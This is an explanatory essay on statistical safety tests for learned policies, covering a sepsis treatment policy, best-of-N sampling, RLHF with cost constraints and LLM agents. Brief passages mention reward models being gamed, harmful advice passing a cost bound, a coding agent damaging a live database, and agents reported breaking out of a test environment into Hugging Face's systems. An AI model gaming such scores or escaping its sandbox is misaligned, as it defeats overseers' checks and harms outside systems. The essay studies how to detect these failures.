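If a survivor scores 100, a death scores −100 and later rewards count in full, a value of 84.5 means that about 8 per cent of patients die, roughly half the actual hospital death rate of 16.4 per cent in the test records. The conversion is rough, since it would turn the doctors' value of 56.9 into a death rate of 22 per cent. But a policy that halved sepsis deaths would be extraordinary. Komorowski and colleagues note that, over the previous 10 to 15 years, attempts to develop new treatments had all failed to reduce deaths from sepsis.

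### How few patients count

This may be because the estimate depends on a small and unusual group of patients. The new policy recommends one dose combination in each situation, so a patient counts fully only if the doctors gave the recommended doses at every decision. Their doses roughly matched the recommendation about 36 per cent of the time for fluid and about 58 per cent for vasopressor.

If matches at different decisions were independent, the chance of matching the fluid dose 18 times in a row would be 0.36¹⁸, or about one in 100 million, and the test records would probably contain no such patient. In reality, more patients will match throughout, because some stays are shorter and because someone who needs no vasopressor now will often need none four hours later. But many of these patients may have needed little treatment. The effective sample size could be tiny even with 79,073 admissions.

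The lopsided spread of the bootstrap results may be a sign of this. The middle half of the estimates for the new policy ran from 84.3 to 87.7, but the median was 84.5, near the bottom of that range. An average over many similarly weighted patients should vary about equally in both directions. A few heavily weighted patients could make the spread lopsided.

Weighted importance sampling makes the problem harder to notice because its estimate always looks plausible, even if the few patients whose treatment matched the policy differ from the rest.

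### Sicker patients and missing information

Komorowski and colleagues also found that death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommendations, and rose as the difference grew. This looks like independent support for the policy, but the same pattern can appear when the dose makes no difference. Suppose severity alone determines who dies:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Doses match the recommendation | Die |
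|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 70% | 8% |
| Severe | 20% | 20% | 50% |

The overall death rate is 16.4 per cent, as in the test records. Among patients whose doses match the recommendations, 11 per cent die, compared with 25 per cent of the others. This gap arises only because doctors' choices are harder to predict in severe cases, but it makes the recommendations look as if they save lives.

Reweighting can correct for the part of how sick a patient is that the system's 48 variables describe, but not for what doctors notice and do not record. Testing on a second group of hospitals does not solve this, because doctors there also notice things they do not record.

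Komorowski and colleagues list some problems with the data. The policy had learned to prevent deaths within 90 days, but the test records contained deaths in hospital instead. The system also had access to some laboratory results that the doctors would not have received in time to use. A reward based only on survival is the same for a patient who recovers fully and one who survives with lasting organ damage.

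### Later work on the sepsis system

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* challenges the study's claims by examining the treatments the system suggests for individual patients. This can reveal problems that don't show up in an average, since a policy with a high estimated value may still recommend a treatment that any specialist would recognise as dangerous.

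After several reviews of their work appeared, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), a more detailed account of the system for other researchers. The original paper had already called for prospective trials, in which the system would receive patients' data in real time.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment and assessed the system against them. This kind of check does not require an estimate of the policy's average performance, so it does not depend on importance weights. But like a Seldonian constraint, it covers only the hazards that someone has defined.

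*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment on how the system's suggestions affect prescribing. It used 24 patient scenarios, some where the suggestions resembled what doctors had actually done and some where they differed. The experiment measured prescribing decisions but not patient survival. A doctor who receives a recommendation may ignore it or follow it only in part. Patients' treatment would then depend on a mixture of the system's choices and the doctor's, and a lower bound for the system alone does not apply to that mixture.

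Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, write that learned treatment policies for sepsis in general still face "a severe evaluation challenge". They propose a new method of off-policy evaluation and a reward that includes important causes of death and indicators from treatment guidelines. A more detailed reward gives the algorithm more to learn from, but the policy may then improve the indicators without saving more lives.

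### Checking bounds in live systems

None of these studies tested its new policy on real users or patients, so the lower bounds could not be compared with performance measured after release. A website could easily make this comparison. At the click rates in the advertising study, a million trajectories from the new policy would be enough to estimate its average performance to within about 0.0006.

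One successful release would be weak evidence that the bounds are reliable. If the bounds were too high 20 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent, four releases in five would still perform at least as well as their bounds. Ruling out an error rate of 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence would take 14 independent releases without a failure, and ruling out 5 per cent would take 59.

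Checking only the policies that pass the safety test would also be misleading, because a policy is more likely to pass when its bound is too high. If every candidate's true performance were slightly below the threshold, every released policy would perform worse than its bound, even if bounds were too high only 5 per cent of the time.

A company that already runs A/B tests could avoid this bias by using the old log to compute a bound for every policy before its trial begins. It could then compare each bound with the measured result, including for policies that would have failed the safety test. The trials would also show how often the test rejects good policies, which the company can't learn if it runs only the policies that pass.

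## Testing changes to language models

A hospital cannot see what a new treatment policy does without treating patients under it, but the developer of a language model can run a new version on recorded prompts and read every response before releasing it. The developer usually doesn't know the outcome, such as whether users would find a response helpful or an expert would judge it correct. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) points out that running the new version takes few resources in this setting, while grading its responses takes many.

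If the developer can pay for grades on the new responses, the test needs no importance weights. With 1,000 prompts, one graded response to each and grades between 0 and 1, the lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality is only 0.04 below the average grade at δ = 0.05, compared with 0.35 below the average for the clinic's reweighted log of the same size. Old logs are useful when the developer cannot get new grades privately, for instance when the grades come from users who saw the old version's responses.

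### Weights over whole responses

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its importance weight is also a product, often of hundreds of factors. If the new version gives each token in a response a probability 2 per cent higher than the old version did, the response's weight is about 52 after 200 tokens and about 20,000 after 500.

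Landesberg and Narayan tested importance weights on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The effective sample size could be below 1 per cent of the log. One candidate was a clone of the logging policy, so every weight should have been 1. Its effective sample size was only 26 per cent of the log because the computed response probabilities were unreliable. In a 200-token response, independent random errors of about 8 per cent in each token's probability ratio would be enough to cause this.

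Evening out the weights then raised the effective sample size above 80 per cent, but the resulting estimates still identified the better of two policies only 47 per cent of the time. Nearly equal weights give an estimate close to the old model's average, whichever candidate the developer is testing.

The log contained too few responses like those the candidates would write. To measure this, Landesberg and Narayan find the average token probability that 90 per cent of a candidate's own responses reach, then calculate the share of logged responses that also reach it. That share was only 19 to 49 per cent for candidates that differed meaningfully from the old model. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on a log when the share is below 70 per cent, and only candidates nearly identical to the old model met that threshold.

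### Best-of-N sampling

Many companies use a model through an interface that returns text without probabilities, so they cannot calculate these weights. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that evaluating one common change, a switch to best-of-N sampling, does not require them. In best-of-N sampling, the company draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. The logging policy is the ordinary model, which is the same as N = 1.

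Suppose the log contains one response to each prompt, with its outcome. Let F be the probability that another response to the same prompt would score lower than the recorded one. The recorded response could be any of the N draws, and it wins only if the other N − 1 all score lower. If scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, its importance weight is therefore

w = N × F^(N−1)

The response's length and probability do not appear in the formula. The weight depends only on the response's rank among the model's other responses:

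| Share of responses that score lower | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.0005 | practically 0 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 3.3 | practically 0 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 13.8 | 19.7 |
| 100% | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| Mean squared weight | 2.3 | 8.3 | 128 |

The weight is never above N. The recorded response is itself a random draw, so F is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and averaging w² over those values gives

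mean squared weight = N² / (2N − 1)

This is roughly N/2. At N = 16, a log of 1,000 prompts has an effective sample size of about 121, however long the responses are.

A model may give the same short answer repeatedly. If a response has probability q, lower-scoring responses have total probability L, and no other response has the same score, the weight becomes [(L + q)^N − L^N] / q. For example, a top-scoring answer that the model gives half the time has a weight of 1.5 at N = 2, because at least one of two draws gives that answer 75 per cent of the time, which is 1.5 times as often as a single draw does.

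The company can estimate the rank by drawing fresh responses to the same prompt and scoring them, without grading any. To avoid bias, Schweisthal and colleagues calculate the share of all possible groups of 15 fresh responses in which every response scores lower than the recorded one, and multiply that share by 16 to estimate the weight at N = 16. If 480 of 511 fresh responses score lower and none ties, the estimated weight is about 6.2.

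They prove that this estimated weight has the right expected value and never exceeds N. If the prompts are independent, multiplying the weight by a non-negative outcome therefore gives one suitable score per prompt for the strict bounds. For example, with 3,973 prompts, N = 16 and 80 per cent accuracy at every rank, the smoothed bound would typically be about 0.71. Schweisthal and colleagues use normal approximations instead, and their main estimator adds a reward model with a doubly robust correction to reduce the variance.

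### Choosing N

A larger N always raises the average score but not necessarily the quality of the responses. If the scoring model likes some kinds of bad response, a large N finds more of them. Schweisthal and colleagues use the log to choose N as follows:

1. For each N on a fixed list, estimate the improvement over N = 1 from the difference between the two doubly robust scores for each prompt.
2. Compute lower bounds on all the improvements that hold simultaneously at 95 per cent confidence.
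3. Choose the N with the highest bound, or keep N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

In the limit of a large log, this rule has at most a 5 per cent chance of picking an N that performs worse than N = 1. The theorem gives no minimum log size.

They tested the rule on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics word problems, where the outcome is whether the final answer is correct. Each simulated log contained one graded response to each of 3,973 problems, and N could be any power of two from 1 to 256. They used three small language models and two scoring models, OASST and Skywork. The table shows the change in accuracy on 1,319 separate problems, in percentage points, averaged over 100 simulated logs. The figures in brackets show how often the chosen N was worse than N = 1.

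| Language model and scoring model | Always N = 256 | N with the highest estimate | N with the highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, OASST | +4.23 (0%) | +4.51 (0%) | +3.98 (0%) |
| Llama, OASST | −0.51 (100%) | −0.09 (53%) | −0.05 (12%) |
| Qwen, OASST | −1.50 (100%) | −0.82 (73%) | −0.19 (14%) |
| Gemma, Skywork | +23.71 (0%) | +22.91 (0%) | +20.57 (0%) |
| Llama, Skywork | +15.92 (0%) | +15.07 (0%) | +14.12 (0%) |
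| Qwen, Skywork | +3.11 (0%) | +2.91 (0%) | +2.23 (0%) |

The lower bound prevented most of the harmful choices, but 12 and 14 per cent are well above the intended 5 per cent. The comparison with 5 per cent is only approximate, because all 100 logs used the same problems and the accuracy figures come from a different set. But the intervals were also too narrow. At N = 256, the doubly robust estimator's 95 per cent intervals for accuracy contained the true value only 75 to 90 per cent of the time.

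The effective sample size at N = 256 was about 25, out of 3,973 problems. When the reward model is usually right, most corrections are small, but a wrong answer that ranks near the top can count up to 256 times. The scores therefore have a long lower tail, which makes the normal approximation overconfident. When N = 512 was also allowed, the rate of harmful choices for Qwen with OASST rose from 14 to 33 per cent.

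Without the reward model, the same rule led to a harmful choice in at most 1 per cent of logs, but much of the benefit was lost. With Qwen and Skywork, the gain was only 0.38 points of a possible 3.11. A company could also exclude values of N that the log is too small to evaluate, as long as it does so before seeing the outcomes.

### A safety test after training on human feedback

Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged, but developers often change the model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a Seldonian safety test to this process.

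They build on an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which learns separate models of helpfulness and harm. The reward model scores helpfulness. The cost model gives each response a number C, which is higher for more harmful responses, and learns from pairs in which people said which response was more harmful:

Pr(people judge response 1 more harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(C₂ − C₁))

Training then looks for a language model with the highest average reward, subject to

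average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the highest average cost the developer will accept. Safe RLHF has no K term. Chittepu and colleagues add it because training checks the constraint many times on the same data and may find a model that only appears to satisfy it. With their settings, K is more than six times the multiplier that the final test uses, so a model that meets the constraint in training has a good chance of passing.

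The final test uses 4,000 held-out data points and the t-test at δ = 0.1. It accepts the new model if

average cost + 1.28 × (standard deviation of cost) / √4,000 ≤ τ

and otherwise returns "No Solution Found". If the standard deviation were 4, the margin would be about 0.08.

The algorithm's listing takes pairs of prompts and responses from the safety data, but the guarantee concerns the average cost of the responses that the new model would write. The proof works only if the scores are unbiased estimates of that average, and scores of another model's stored responses are biased unless the developer reweights them. The developer therefore has to run the new model on the held-out prompts, so the method is an example of the safety test but not of off-policy evaluation.

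The guarantee is also only about the cost model's scores, not harm itself. If the cost model scores some kind of dangerous advice as harmless, the language model can give that advice and still pass. Because the bound is on an average, many harmless responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

The threshold is also a problem because the formula for people's choices depends only on the difference between two costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that push harmful responses above 0 and harmless ones below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out, so a cost of 0 has no fixed meaning unless the developer checks it against responses that people have labelled harmful or harmless.

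The error rate was measured in 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, and 1,000 training examples. No trial returned a model whose average cost was too high. If the trials were independent, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below about 9.5 per cent, just under the permitted 10. Every candidate also passed the test, so the trials do not show how well the test rejects bad candidates.

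A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B and thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. The new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but each threshold had only one trial. GPT-4o mini compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's response less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. It rated the new method's response more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the guarantee assumes the mix of prompts stays the same after release, and that users may reword harmful requests to avoid detection.

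### Connecting a learned score to real outcomes

Landesberg and Narayan's method corrects for the difference between an automatic score and the outcome the developer cares about. It obtains expensive labels of that outcome for a small sample of responses and fits a curve that converts the automatic score into an expected label. It applies this curve to fresh responses from each candidate policy, then checks the predicted labels for a few of that candidate's responses against real ones. If the average error is clearly not zero, the developer must fit a new curve or give no figure for that candidate.

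On the Chatbot Arena prompts, intervals calculated from the raw scores as if they were real outcomes missed the true value in all 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time. With labels for 5 per cent of the responses, the method ranked 99 per cent of pairs of policies correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. The check also flagged a deliberately unhelpful policy, whose real grades averaged 0.31 below the curve's predictions. However, the "real" labels came from GPT-5, so the results measure agreement with a stronger model rather than with people.

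Passing the check does not prove that the error is zero. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average estimated from 250 labels is still uncertain by about 0.025 in either direction. The developer has to include that uncertainty in the bound, which matters most when the expected improvement is only a few hundredths.

### Agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Its trajectory weight is the product of the ratios for every token in every action. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) calculated these weights for agents that answer questions, shop on a simulated website and carry out tasks in text-based worlds. The weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders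 of magnitude, and weighted importance sampling in effect relied on a single trajectory.

An analyst can make the weights manageable by evaluating a simpler decision. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) considers only which tool and conversational style the agent chose at each turn, not the exact words. Weights were capped at 50, and at most 0.29 per cent reached the cap. But the method treats each turn as a separate decision, so a style that pleases users today but makes them stop using the service next week could still score well. The paper does not claim an unbiased estimate of long-term performance.

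Liu and colleagues avoid weights by training a model of the environment on the old agent's records. The new agent acts in this model, which generates what the agent would see after each action. The method leaves out the old agent's probabilities because they are usually unknown. Leaving them out also keeps the simulated runs close to what the old agent did.

Liu and colleagues compared the estimated ranking of policies with the true one in six tests. The average rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 means a perfect match, compared with −0.61 for importance sampling. But five of the tests included only five policies each, all versions of one agent with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of its actions replaced by random ones. In one test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. They didn't measure the accuracy of the estimated values, and they give no bound on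 the total error. A developer could use the simulation to choose a candidate, but a safety test has to compare the candidate's value with a threshold.

Neither approach can provide evidence about actions the old agent never took. Suppose a new coding agent has permission to change a live database, which the old one lacked, and would use it in 30 per cent of its runs. The old agent's log would look the same whether all of those runs damaged data or none did. A valid 95 per cent lower bound on the new agent's share of harmless runs can therefore exceed 0.70 in at most 5 per cent of logs, however large the logs are and even if every logged run was harmless. A simulation can produce a higher figure only by assuming something about how the database would respond.

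Language models often give some probability to every possible action, so the support condition may hold in theory. But if the old agent would use a certain command only once in a trillion runs, a log of a million runs will almost certainly not contain it, and the developer learns no more than if the probability were zero.

The developer then has to try the action somewhere. The training method in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) returns an agent's tools to a saved state, then runs both the recorded decision and an alternative from that point. The comparison is fair only if the saved state reproduces the environment exactly and the log contains the true probability that each decision was selected for replay. A developer can save and restore a database or a set of files, but not a customer's reaction or someone else's website.

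Trying actions in a test environment is safe only if the agent cannot get out of it. OpenAI's August 2026 report describes an incident in which agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a cybersecurity evaluation.
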